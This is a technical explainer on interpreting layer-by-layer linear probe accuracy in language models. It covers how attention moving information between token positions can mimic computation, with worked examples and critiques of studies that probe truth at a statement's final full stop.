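# Moved or computed? Token position and attention in layer-by-layer probe accuracy

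## What a layer-by-layer accuracy curve at one token can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal states, while the model stays fixed. The property might be whether a word is a verb, whether a statement is true, or how long the coming answer will be. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the state by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A property is linearly readable from a state if a linear probe predicts it above chance on held-out examples.

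A language model has one state for each token at each layer. Researchers often choose one token position to stand for the whole text (the aggregation token, usually the last token of a prompt or the full stop of a statement), train a separate probe on it at every layer, and plot accuracy against depth. The resulting layer-wise accuracy curve tends to peak before the final layer and then fall. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, appended either a correct or a wrong one-token answer to 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, and trained probes at the answer token to tell the two cases apart. In six models, accuracy rose from chance at the input to a peak between 0.74 and 0.85, reached between a fifth and just over half of the way through the layers, and then dropped by 0.07 to 0.12 by the final layer. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space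 and Transformer Architectures* (2025) also probes a single position, the final prompt token. Accuracy peaks before the output layer in all 42 of its pairs of model and task, and in the middle third of the network in 35 of them.

Such a rise may mean that the model is computing the property gradually, a little more at each layer. But the same rise appears when the property was readable all along from earlier tokens and the intervening layers only moved it to the probed position. Knowing the parts of the model helps explain why both processes can produce the same curve.

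### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its input embedding. Write h(i,0) for the embedding at position i. Each layer then updates the state at every position by addition:

h(i,l+1) = h(i,l) + a(i,l) + f(i,l)

Here a(i,l) is the output of the attention sublayer and f(i,l) is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at one position the residual stream. It is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

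The MLP at position i takes only the state at i as input, while attention also takes states from other positions. Elhage and colleagues break the work of an attention head, one component of attention, into three steps. The head first multiplies the state at each position j by a matrix to get a value vector. It then forms a weighted sum of these vectors, with positive weights A(i,j) that add up to one. Finally, it multiplies the sum by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. The weights come from comparing a query vector, derived from the state at i, with a key vector, derived from the state at j.

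In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask sets A(i,j) to zero whenever j comes after i, so the state at position i can depend only on tokens 1 to i. This is the usual reason for probing the last token, whose state is the only one that can depend on the whole text. BERT, an older model that many probing studies use, has no such mask, so each position can depend on all the others.

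Of the three terms on the right-hand side, only a(i,l) brings in information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current token, because nothing moves information between positions.

### Why the curve starts at chance

Suppose that every statement in a dataset ends with a full stop and that the probe is applied to that token. At layer 0 the probe's input is the embedding of a full stop, which is identical in every example, so its output is identical too. On a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, the probe's accuracy is therefore exactly 50%. Its AUC (the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half) is exactly 0.5. The layer-0 baseline at a fixed token is also at chance for any other label, such as sentiment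 or whether the third word begins with a k.

If attention added nothing that differed between examples, the state at the full stop would enter the first MLP identical in every example and stay identical through every later layer. Probe accuracy would therefore stay at chance throughout. Any rise in accuracy at a fixed token requires attention, however much the MLPs later process what attention adds.

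This makes the bottom of the curve much less informative than it looks. A plot that climbs from 50% to 95% invites the thought that the model began in ignorance and ended in knowledge, but the 50% follows from the choice of token and would be the same for any model. (The measured layer-0 values for truth belong to the experiments at the full stop in the next section.)

Some models, including BERT, add to each token's embedding a vector that encodes its position in the text. A full stop in ninth place then differs from one in fourteenth place before any attention has acted, so a probe can read the length of the text from it. If the false statements in a dataset are slightly longer than the true ones, that alone will raise layer-0 accuracy above chance. Many newer models instead use rotary position embeddings, which act inside the attention computation. Attention scores in these models therefore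 depend on positional information that the residual stream does not contain, as *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out. A probe on such a model cannot read length from the full stop at layer 0, but attention can still make length readable at layer 1.

When the probed token varies from example to example, however, chance accuracy at layer 0 is informative, because accuracy could have been higher. In Marín's experiment, the probed token is the answer itself, so chance accuracy at layer 0 means that a linear probe could not predict the label from the choice of answer words. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) includes both fixed and varying tokens. It reports probes for four types of sentence construction at five positions: the subject, the verb, the object, the determiner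 and the marker that opens every BERT input. Accuracy at all five positions is near chance (25%) at layer 1 and above 90% at layer 2.

Low initial accuracy was expected at the opening marker, which is always the same token in the same place. It is somewhat informative at the verb, since verbs differ and a telling verb could have identified the construction by itself. Accuracy at five positions then rose from near chance to 90% in one layer, which shows that attention delivered something to all of them at once. But no curve at a single position can show whether the words of the sentence, taken together, already identified the construction, because that depends on the embeddings of all the words.

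### The layer-0 argument in a study of output length

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) argue from the layer-0 baseline, and their study shows how much that argument can establish. They ask whether a linear probe can estimate how many tokens remain in an answer while a model is writing it. For an answer of T tokens, the target at position t is T − t. For the layer-by-layer version, they trained a separate probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the states at every position of the answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly through the middle third and levelled off in the upper third at around 80 tokens. A probe with access to all layers at once did better than any single-layer probe.

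At layer 0, the error was far higher than that of the all-layers probe. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the signal is not a property of the current token in isolation. This is right, and it is informative here because the current token varies. A closing phrase or a final number alone might well have indicated that the answer was nearly over.

But the conclusion rules out only one source, which leaves every other token in the prompt and in the answer so far. A long question tends to get a long answer, and a question with certain words may need more steps. Attention could move such cues to the current position, where a probe would read them without any further computation by the model, and the curve would fall through the middle layers in the same way.

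Merzouk and colleagues made a related measurement on the same problems, but with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and at a different position. They predicted the total length of the answer from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens, and the probe reduced it to 42.3. A regression that used only the length of the prompt and a weighted count of its words, with no model states, reached 50.5. Surface cues therefore account for about half of the probe's gain (8.2 tokens of 16.4). The other half may reflect computation by the model, but it may also reflect word order or other features of the prompt that a word count misses and an embedding holds.

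The layer-0 baseline also averages over positions, so a current token that explains little on average may still explain nearly everything at one particular word. In a further test on Qwen3-4B, using a probe that reads all layers together, including layer 0, the estimate of remaining length jumped by 72.8 tokens on average at the 55 places where the model wrote "Wait", against a drop of 0.7 at comparable positions. This does not establish that the model revises its estimate when it notices a mistake. Merzouk and colleagues caution that the comparison did not hold the token fixed, so the probe may just have a large weight on the word "Wait", which tends to precede long continuations.

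### Three ways to get the same rise

If a probe for truth succeeds at the full stop of "The city of Paris is in France.", attention must have brought some information there. That information could have been any of three things.

The information that reached the full stop may have been just the identities of earlier tokens, such as "Paris" and "France". The probe would then predict the label directly from those identities, which is possible when a list of the words is enough to determine the property. For truth, this would require certain words to appear more often in true statements than in false ones, as happens in badly balanced datasets.

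The model may instead have computed the property at an earlier position, with attention then copying the result to the probed token. The state at "France" is the first that can depend on both names. If truth becomes readable there at layer 10 and attention copies it to the full stop at layer 14, the curve at the full stop rises four layers after truth became readable at "France".

Alternatively, the pieces of information may have reached the full stop separately, and the model combined them there. Only in this case does the rise in probe accuracy at that token show where the model computed the result.

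From here on, "moved information" refers to the first two cases, in which the property was already linearly readable from earlier positions, separately or jointly, and attention brought it to the probed position. A "computed feature" is the third case, in which the property became linearly readable at the probed position although the same kind of probe could not have read it from the earlier states, taken together, from which the model built it. In the second case the model did compute the property, so it is correct to say that the model computes truth, but wrong to say that it does so at the probed token and layer.

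The second and third cases have both been observed in very small transformers. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained such models on artificial sequences of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. The attributes were either both correct or both random, so a model could predict the second attribute better if it encoded whether the first was correct. In some training runs of models with more than one layer, truth became readable at the first attribute and was then copied to the second subject. In other runs, the second subject attended directly to the earlier subject and attribute, and truth was readable only at the second subject. A probe on the second subject succeeds in both cases, so telling them apart requires probing the first attribute as well.

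The depth at which a curve rises has the same ambiguity, because moving information between positions takes layers too. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) measures this in Llama2-7B for words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. It uses activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with the matching state from another run and measures the effect on the output. The experiment uses pairs of words that differ in a single piece, patches the state at the last piece layer by layer, and records the layer at which the effect reaches a fixed threshold. This was layer 2 for two-piece words and layer 5 for three-piece words that differed in the first piece. Another 4,609 pairs, which differed only in the middle piece, made it possible to separate the effect of distance from that of the number of pieces. The layer tracked how far the differing piece was from the last position,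 not just the number of pieces. If a probe at the last position becomes accurate three layers later, the reason may therefore be that the information had farther to travel.

The peak of a curve also does not show where in the model the answer is determined. After probing, Marín used patching to replace the states of the wrong-answer run with those of the correct-answer run, one layer at a time. In the two models where the procedure worked cleanly, no band of layers consistently restored the correct answer. He leaves open whether the mechanism is spread over many layers or is somewhere that single-layer patching misses.

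### What "computed" can mean

The definition of a computed feature rests on readability, and there is a reason for not resting it on information. A transformer's states are a function of its input. Nothing the model does to a text can add information about that text. Write H(l) for the states of all positions at layer l, X for the text and Y for the property. Since each layer takes only the one below as its input, the data-processing inequality of information theory gives

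I(Y; H(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(l)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) draws the uncomfortable consequence for probing. Under a mild assumption, the states of a model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If a probe is supposed to measure how much a model "knows" about grammar, the raw sentence knows just as much. What remains is some notion of how easy the information is to extract, and the paper asks for a more formal definition of that. A successor, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), offers one. It measures what an observer with limited data can learn from a state, and this quantity need not obey the inequality, so processing can increase it.

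Using only linear probes is a cruder way to do the same thing. "Computed" then means "made linearly readable", so whether a property counts as computed depends on the kind of probe. A property that counts as computed for a linear probe might count as moved for a more powerful probe that could decode it from the embeddings.

The inequality applies to all the positions together and does not limit a single position in the same way. At layer 0, the state at the full stop holds no information about the statement, but by layer 15 it may hold a good deal that attention has brought in from other positions. A curve at one token can therefore show information increasing with depth even though the total across the text cannot increase.

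The cases cannot be sorted by component, with attention moving information and the MLP computing it, because attention also computes. If attention weights were fixed, attention would only move and add information. But the weights depend on how the state at one position matches the state at another, and matching two states is a computation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of attention heads ("concordance heads") attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two match, and another set ("discordance heads") does so when they clash, so the check takes place in the attention weights. They found no clear evidence for the expected mechanism, in which the model first retrieves the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated one. When they weakened yellow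 and added red on the colour word's side of the comparison, the answer flipped to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. This evidence comes from a few prompts on one model, but one such case is enough to show that the simple division of labour does not always hold.

### Two cities and two countries

A small example makes the line between moved and computed exact. Take two cities, Paris and Rome, and two countries, France and Italy. They allow four statements of the form "Paris is in France", two true and two false. Suppose that attention carries the embeddings of both names to the full stop and averages them, and that a linear probe reads the average. The probe's score is then a number for the city plus a number for the country, with any constant absorbed into either:

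| | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | f(Paris) + g(France), true | f(Paris) + g(Italy), false |
| Rome | f(Rome) + g(France), false | f(Rome) + g(Italy), true |

The two true scores and the two false scores have the same sum, f(Paris) + f(Rome) + g(France) + g(Italy). If the probe were right about all four statements, both true scores would lie above the threshold and both false scores below it, so the sums would differ. The probe can therefore get at most three right. It gets three right if, for example, f(Paris) = g(France) = 1, the other two values are 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The true statements then score 2 and 0, the false ones both score 1, and the probe misclassifies only the statement pairing Rome with Italy.

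The AUC is worse, at 0.5. Because the totals are equal, the true scores lie either outside the false ones, as in this example, or between them. In both cases, barring ties, the true statement scores higher in exactly two of the four comparisons between a true and a false statement. No choice of embeddings or weights changes this. Concatenating the two embeddings instead of averaging them doesn't help either, because the score is still a sum of a city part and a country part.

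One non-linear step is enough to make truth linearly readable. Suppose an MLP unit receives 1 for Paris and 1 for France, and outputs the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. It outputs 1 if both names are present and 0 otherwise. If a second unit does the same for Rome and Italy, the two outputs add up to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly. Truth in this dataset is therefore a clear example of a computed feature.

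The accuracy curve for the property "contains a positive word" could match the one for truth, even if the model has computed nothing in the sense at issue. If the embeddings of positive words have a component of 1 along some direction and those of other words have 0, the average over a text of n tokens with k positive words has a component of k/n along that direction. This is 0 if the text has no positive word and at least 1/n if it has one or more, so a suitable threshold separates the two cases for texts up to any given length. A single attention head with equal weights can move this average to the full stop in the first layer, so probe accuracy there can rise from exactly 50% to 100%.

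The impossibility holds only because the four statements are balanced. If a dataset has France mostly in true statements and Italy mostly in false ones, a score for the country alone beats chance, even if nothing checks for a match. Real collections of true and false sentences are rarely as balanced as the table, so the controls in a later section compare probes on internal states with probes on the embeddings of the whole text.

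Ravfogel and colleagues prove a version of this example as a theorem and also show it in a trained model. Their theorem concerns a transformer with one layer of attention, equal attention weights and no MLP. For the weights that such a model tends to learn, they prove that no linear probe can separate true from false pairs before the final normalization, which divides a state by its length. They do this by adding up the inequalities for two true and two false samples, much as above. After the normalization, a linear probe can separate the pairs.

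For each subject, the attention layer adds the correct attribute and subtracts the subject. For each attribute, it adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts the attribute. These contributions cancel if the pair matches but all remain if it doesn't, so the vector is longer for a false pair. If the two subject terms have strengths α1 and α2 and the two attribute terms have strengths β1 and β2, the squared length of the combined contribution is greater for a false pair by 2α1α2 + 2β1β2. A linear probe cannot use this difference directly because length is not a linear function of a vector. But once the model divides by the length, every constant component of the state is larger for true pairs than for false ones, which a linear probe can detect.

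A version with learned embeddings, learned attention, 512 subjects and 512 attributes behaved as the theorem predicts. The attention head roughly averaged the subject and attribute. Probes did no better than guessing the majority class on the input embeddings or after attention, and succeeded only after the normalization. During training, the model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500.

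Large models do not necessarily use this mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for it in Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on ordinary text, and found no evidence that normalization makes truth readable in that model. The signal emerged gradually over many layers.

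## True and false statements read at the final full stop

Many studies of truth in language models probe the hidden state at a statement's final full stop. The practice goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which used LLaMA-2 models and short template statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." Marks and Tegmark chose this position after an activation-patching experiment, a method that shows which states affect the model's verdict but not where the model computes it.

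### Replacing Chicago with Toronto

Marks and Tegmark gave the model a prompt containing three statements about cities. The first two were labeled (Tokyo in Japan, TRUE; Hanoi in Poland, FALSE). The third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", was followed by "This statement is:", so the model had to supply the label. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the third statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and stored the state at every position and layer. They then ran it repeatedly on the Chicago prompt, each time replacing one state with its Toronto counterpart, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.

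In LLaMA-2-13B, the replacement mattered for three groups of states. The first is at the city name and probably represents the city. The second is at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives the label, and decoding these states directly into words produces "true" or "TRUE". The third lies between them, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the states in this third group store whether the statement is true.

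Patching shows that later layers use something in these states that differs between the two prompts. But the prompts differ in the city and in everything that follows from it. The full stop might hold only the information that the city is Toronto, which the model might compare with "Canada" later, at the end of the prompt. It might hold an already computed truth value that attention copied from the word "Canada". Or the model might have computed the truth value at the full stop. Putting the Toronto state there would push the answer towards TRUE in all three cases.

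The last word is at least as good a candidate as the full stop for where the model compares the two names, since it is the first position whose state can depend on both. Models also don't always store the information at the full stop. In Marks and Tegmark's patching experiments, the 7B and 13B models did so on every dataset tested, but the 70B model did so for statements about cities and not for statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

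### What the state at layer 15 contains

For the rest of their study, Marks and Tegmark read the deepest end-of-statement state, which in LLaMA-2-13B is at the full stop in layer 15. They removed the labelled examples from the input, so the model was no longer prompted to judge anything. They then plotted the states along their top two principal components, the directions in which the states varied most. True and false statements separated clearly in the 13B and 70B models, and the exact layer made little difference.

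The plots at the last word sometimes separated true and false statements less cleanly because the top principal components captured the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether they were true or false. This is a good reason to plot the full stop instead, but it doesn't show that truth is harder to read at the last word. Principal components follow the largest variation in the data, while a trained probe can use a smaller difference that tracks truth.

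The separation appeared suddenly in the early-middle layers, and later for statements with a more complicated structure, such as "It is the case both that … and that …". Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model develops its understanding in stages, from surface features to abstract ones. Distance could also explain some or all of the delay, because the first fact in a conjunction is many tokens before the full stop, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that information from farther away takes more layers to arrive.

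Negation gives better evidence that the model computes something. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction, and the same statements with "not" separate in the opposite direction. The two directions then rotate until they are at right angles, and in later layers they line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest as one reading that the state first reflects whether the city and country are closely associated, as they are in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and only later whether the statement is true. Truth across both sets depends on how the association combines with "not". As with the city-country match in the previous section, a sum of separate scores cannot capture that combination, so the model must compute it somewhere. But because "not" comes before the country, the state at the country can already depend on every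 word of the statement, and the rotation at the full stop may be a delayed copy of a change there.

The transfer results also count against the simplest version of the confound, in which the probe only recognises words. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish statements in the two larger models. The two datasets have no answer words in common, so a probe that had only learned which answers tend to be true would have failed. The probes also cannot have measured only how probable the text is. Probability and truth are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95 for the 70B model), but the correlation reverses when the statements contain "not" (r = −0.89). Probes trained on probable and improbable non-factual text did worse than chance on datasets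 where the correlation is negative.

Finally, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the direction they had found. They took the vector from the average false state to the average true state, added it to the end-of-statement states of false Spanish statements, and asked the model for a label. Write D⁺ and D⁻ for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on true and false statements, and D* for the average on false statements after the shift. The effect is then

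(D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

which is 0 if the shift changes nothing and 1 if the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths. A direction from city statements with and without "not" had an effect of 0.85 in the 13B model, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97 the other way.

This goes beyond the Toronto experiment because the later layers must be responding to something more general at these positions than the identity of a name. The added vector is the same for every statement and comes from sentences about cities, so it contains nothing about any particular Spanish word. The more general property may not be exactly truth, because a direction from the non-factual text, which separates probable from improbable endings, also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54.

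A probe's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the model uses its direction. With only city statements as training data, shifting the activations along the difference of averages had effects of 0.77 and 0.90. Shifting them along the direction found by logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. The shift covered both the last word and the full stop, so it can't show at which of the two the model computes whether the statement is true.

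### Removing the full stop

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measures what the full stop itself contributes. This unreviewed study by an independent researcher covers 14 models with fewer than four billion parameters each. Most of its measurements use 250 pairs of statements from CounterFact, a dataset of single facts. The statements in each pair differ only in the answer, as in "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Many of the facts are obscure. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the most detailed results, completed only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly.

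Vicidomini compares a full linear probe with a much simpler method. For each pair, Vicidomini subtracts the state of the false statement from that of the true one to get a difference vector dᵢ, then finds the unit vector v that maximises the sum of (v·dᵢ)² over all pairs. Because the terms are squared, swapping the true and false statements in a pair does not change the result, so finding v requires knowing which statements belong together but not which is true. Truth labels are needed only to choose which end of the direction counts as true. On CounterFact, at the layer where it works best, this direction reaches an AUC of 0.792 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the full probe reaches 0.854. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the figures are 0.938 and 0.989.

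All these readings come from the full stop. When Vicidomini left it out, so that the probed token was the answer word, the AUC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 over six models (from 0.480 to 0.549) instead of exactly 0.500. The average gap between the full probe and the single direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The truth directions at the two positions had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of more than 60 degrees, so a probe from one position should not be expected to work at the other.

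Vicidomini concludes that without the full stop the single direction mostly captures the answer word, which "occupies a single direction of embedding space". This is doubtful because CounterFact has many answers, and the difference between "French" and "Russian" does not point the same way as the difference between "Asia" and "Europe". Word identity should be spread over many directions, and the layer-0 result suggests that it predicts the label only weakly. The gap may instead have shrunk because the full probe became worse, or because truth is more concentrated at the answer word, if the model first forms it there, than in the copy that reaches the full stop. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the change in the gap alone.

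### The answer word can still reach the full stop

At the final full stop, the probed token is the same in both statements of a pair. Vicidomini infers that the model must have "computed and transported" any difference between the two states. The difference must have been transported, because only attention can introduce one at a fixed token, as the previous section explains, but it does not follow that the model computed it. The full stop removes the answer word from the probed position at layer 0, but one attention head can bring the word's identity back in the first layer.

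Suppose that half of the answer words in a dataset end a true statement 70% of the time, the other half do so 30% of the time, and all are equally common. A probe that identifies the answer word is then 70% accurate. At the full stop, its accuracy is exactly 50% at layer 0 and rises to 70% once a head has copied the word there. The curve passes the layer-0 control even though the model has not computed whether any statement is true. Keeping both statements of a pair in the same training or test set, as Vicidomini does, does not prevent this, because answers such as language names recur across pairs.

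The remedy is a pooled embedding baseline, which trains the same kind of probe on the average of the input embeddings of the whole statement. For matched pairs, it is easy to see what this baseline measures. The probe's score is an average of one number per token, and the shared words contribute the same amount to both scores. If the two statements have equally many tokens, n, then

score(true) − score(false) = [r(true answer) − r(false answer)] / n

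where r is the number that the probe assigns to a word. Which statement of a pair scores higher therefore depends only on the two answers, and the baseline amounts to asking whether some answers tend to be true whatever the question.

The reading at layer 0 without the full stop comes close to answering this question, since it predicts the label from the embedding of the answer word. By that measure, the answer words in CounterFact are only slightly unbalanced, with a value of 0.534. This is well below most of the readings at the full stop, where the single direction reaches between 0.616 and 0.876 in the 14 models. Vicidomini cites the 0.534 figure as a reason for adding the full stop, but it is also the best evidence in the study that the results at the full stop are not mainly due to unbalanced words.

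It still cannot replace the baseline. Vicidomini does not specify whether the single direction or the full probe produced the 0.534, and a single direction could miss associations that the full probe would find. The reading also covers only the last piece of any answer that the tokenizer splits.

For each city in their dataset, Marks and Tegmark drew the false country with a probability equal to that country's share of the true statements, so that statements ending in "China", for example, would not be true disproportionately often. The balance is not quite exact, because a Chinese city can never draw China as its false country. If a fifth of the cities were Chinese and every other country were rare, about 56% of the statements ending in "China" would still be true. But a probe that used only the country would be right just 52% of the time, far too little to explain the clear separation they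 found.

Another control in Vicidomini's study could not have failed. The study finds a separate truth direction for each of 33 types of fact in CounterFact, such as a person's mother tongue or the continent a place is on, and the pattern of angles between these directions is similar across the 14 models. To show that the pattern does not come from the vocabulary, Vicidomini repeats the calculation at layer 0 and finds that all 528 cosines between the directions equal 1.0000. But at layer 0, every state is the embedding of the same full stop, so every difference between a true and a false statement is zero. Given a table of zeros, a standard numerical routine returns the same default vector each time, which would make every cosine 1. The calculation did not use the embeddings of the words that distinguish the types, so it cannot rule them out as the source of the pattern.

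A comparison at an early layer is more informative. Agreement between models averages only 0.027 there and is 0.554 higher on average at the layers where truth is most readable. Attention has already acted by the early layer, so information about the words could have reached the full stop, but it may not have done so yet. Computing the same directions from pooled embeddings would remove that doubt.

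### Attention and MLP outputs at the peak

If truth reaches the full stop through attention, one might look for it in what attention adds there. Vicidomini fits the single direction separately to the attention output, the MLP output and the whole residual stream, at the layer where the stream is most readable. These are the AUCs for five of the models:

| Model | Whole stream | Attention output | MLP output |
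|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.821 | 0.772 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.612 | 0.674 | 0.613 |

Attention scores higher than the MLP in all 14 models, and in ten of them the difference exceeds 0.03, the smallest that Vicidomini counts as real. The attention output is also more readable than the whole stream, because the stream includes what all the earlier layers have added, and a single direction follows the largest differences, whether or not they concern truth. The full probe, which can disregard unrelated differences, reaches 0.854 on the stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about the same as the single direction on the attention output.

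These readings do not show that attention computes truth. For one attention head, a linear score w of the output at the full stop, position i, is

w · a(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) · (w · M n(j))

where n(j) is the normalized state at position j on entering the layer, M combines the head's two matrices, and A(i,j) are the attention weights. If the weights were the same for every statement, the right-hand side would be a linear score of the incoming states taken together. A linear probe could then succeed on the attention output only if a linear probe could already have succeeded on those states. So an AUC of 0.845 has two possible sources. Truth may have been linearly readable before the layer, at the answer word, at the full stop itself or across several positions. Or the attention weights may differ between true and false statements, as in the heads that Kamath and colleagues found matching a colour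 to a banana. Finding out which would require readings at the other positions or a comparison of the weights.

The MLP's AUC of 0.734 is hard to interpret for a different reason. The state the MLP receives at the full stop already contains information about truth, so its output should contain some too. Because the AUC comes from a separately fitted direction, it also doesn't show whether the output strengthens or weakens the truth signal in the stream. Vicidomini therefore also measures how far each output moves true and false statements apart along the stream's own truth direction, in units of their standard deviation. The result depends on where one fits that direction. With a direction fitted after the MLP acts, the MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B appears to strengthen the signal (+0.57). With one fitted just before, the MLP appears to weaken it (−0.41), while attention strengthens it (+1.31). Vicidomini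 attributes much of the first result to circularity, since the stream after the MLP includes the MLP's own output, which pulls the fitted direction towards it.

The same objection applies to the figure for attention, because the state just before the MLP already includes the attention output. Directions fitted at earlier layers avoid the problem, because the states there include neither output. In dense models, which have no separate expert modules, these directions give the same signs nearly everywhere.

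This helps explain why accuracy falls after its peak. Vicidomini set the MLP outputs to zero in the three layers after the peak and refitted the direction. The AUC rose in all nine models, for instance from 0.712 to 0.815 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Setting the attention outputs to zero instead made little difference in that model but lowered the AUC of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.740 to 0.593. One would expect these results if the MLPs kept overwriting the signal at the full stop while attention kept bringing it in from other positions. But a head can also attend to the full stop itself, so the signal may not have come from other positions.

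### A truth direction from one attention layer

In the one-layer transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues, described in the previous section, attention does much of the comparing, yet a linear probe on the attention output would fail to detect truth. The attention weights are equal, so the argument above applies, and truth becomes linearly readable only when the model divides the state vector by its length.

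When the subject and attribute match, the vectors that attention adds for them cancel and sum to 0. When they do not match, four different vectors remain. If, for example, these have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, their sum has length √4 = 2. Suppose every state also has a constant component of 1, perpendicular to the rest. The state then has length 1 for a true pair and √5, about 2.24, for a false one. Dividing each state by its length makes the constant component 1 for true pairs and about 0.45 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them.

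Attention was essential here because it compared the remembered attribute with the one in the text, but someone comparing components with linear probes would attribute the result to the normalization alone. A probe's accuracy on an attention output therefore doesn't show whether attention computed anything. The good readings in Vicidomini's models do suggest that those models don't rely on this mechanism alone at the peak layer, because it would leave the raw attention output unreadable to a linear probe.

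The toy models also show that probe results can depend heavily on the probe's position. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models with learned attention and states of 256 numbers on sets of 512 to 4,096 subjects. Truth was barely readable at the attribute (AUC 0.57 to 0.60) but clearly readable at the second subject (AUC 0.86 to 0.91). These models therefore computed truth at the second subject, which, like the full stop, comes after the answer. In four of five training runs, three-layer models instead copied it there from the attribute.

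Ravfogel and colleagues also suggest why a model would retain information about whether an earlier statement was true. False statements tend to occur together, so detecting one can help a model predict the text that follows. In a corpus of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if they were independent. In Llama-3-8B, putting false sentences instead of true ones before a statement lowered the probability of its correct answer, in one comparison by a factor of about 4.5. Shifting the states towards the average state for true statements raised the probability again. This explains why the information should be available after a statement has ended, but the model could equally well retrieve it from the last word.

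### Probing every token in the statement

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to reading only the last token, arguing that this assumes the model faithfully carries the signal to the end of the statement. They would look at the token that determines whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." Since that token is not known in advance, their probe considers every token.

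Training has three stages. The first trains a linear classifier that treats each statement as a bag of token states with one label. For a probe that detects truth, a true statement must contain at least one token that scores as true, and no token in any other statement may score as true. The second stage scores every token in the true statements and labels the highest-scoring ones as true, provided they belong to the part that determines whether the statement is true. All other tokens are labeled not true. The third stage trains an ordinary linear classifier on these token labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such probe for true statements, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither, then combine the three. A final calibration step lets the combined probe return more than one label, or none, when the prediction is uncertain.

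The "neither" statements are about invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three datasets that combine these statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings. Three of the rival probes, including one that uses the difference of averages from Marks and Tegmark, distinguish only true from false and read the last token. With the same kind of calibration added so that they could also return "neither", these probes did moderately well on new statements from the dataset they were trained on and worse on the other datasets. They often labelled invented cities and medicines confidently as true or false. The all-token probe did much better on both counts.

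But the all-token probe has a third class as well as access to more tokens, unlike the two-class probes. A fourth classifier, which is linear and has all three classes but learns only from the last token, helps separate the effects of these two differences. On new statements from its own dataset, read at the last token, it did about as well as the all-token probe. Most of the advantage over the two-class probes on familiar data therefore seems to come from the third class. The result also means that the last token contains the information in these models, whatever its origin. The all-token probe still did better on unfamiliar datasets, so training on more tokens may give a direction that is less specific to one topic.

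The three-class scores raise another form of the confound. Invented names combine word pieces in unusual ways, so a probe may recognise "neither" from those pieces rather than from a failed retrieval of the fact. Attention could carry that cue to any later token. A probe on the statements' pooled embeddings would show how well the names alone predict "neither".

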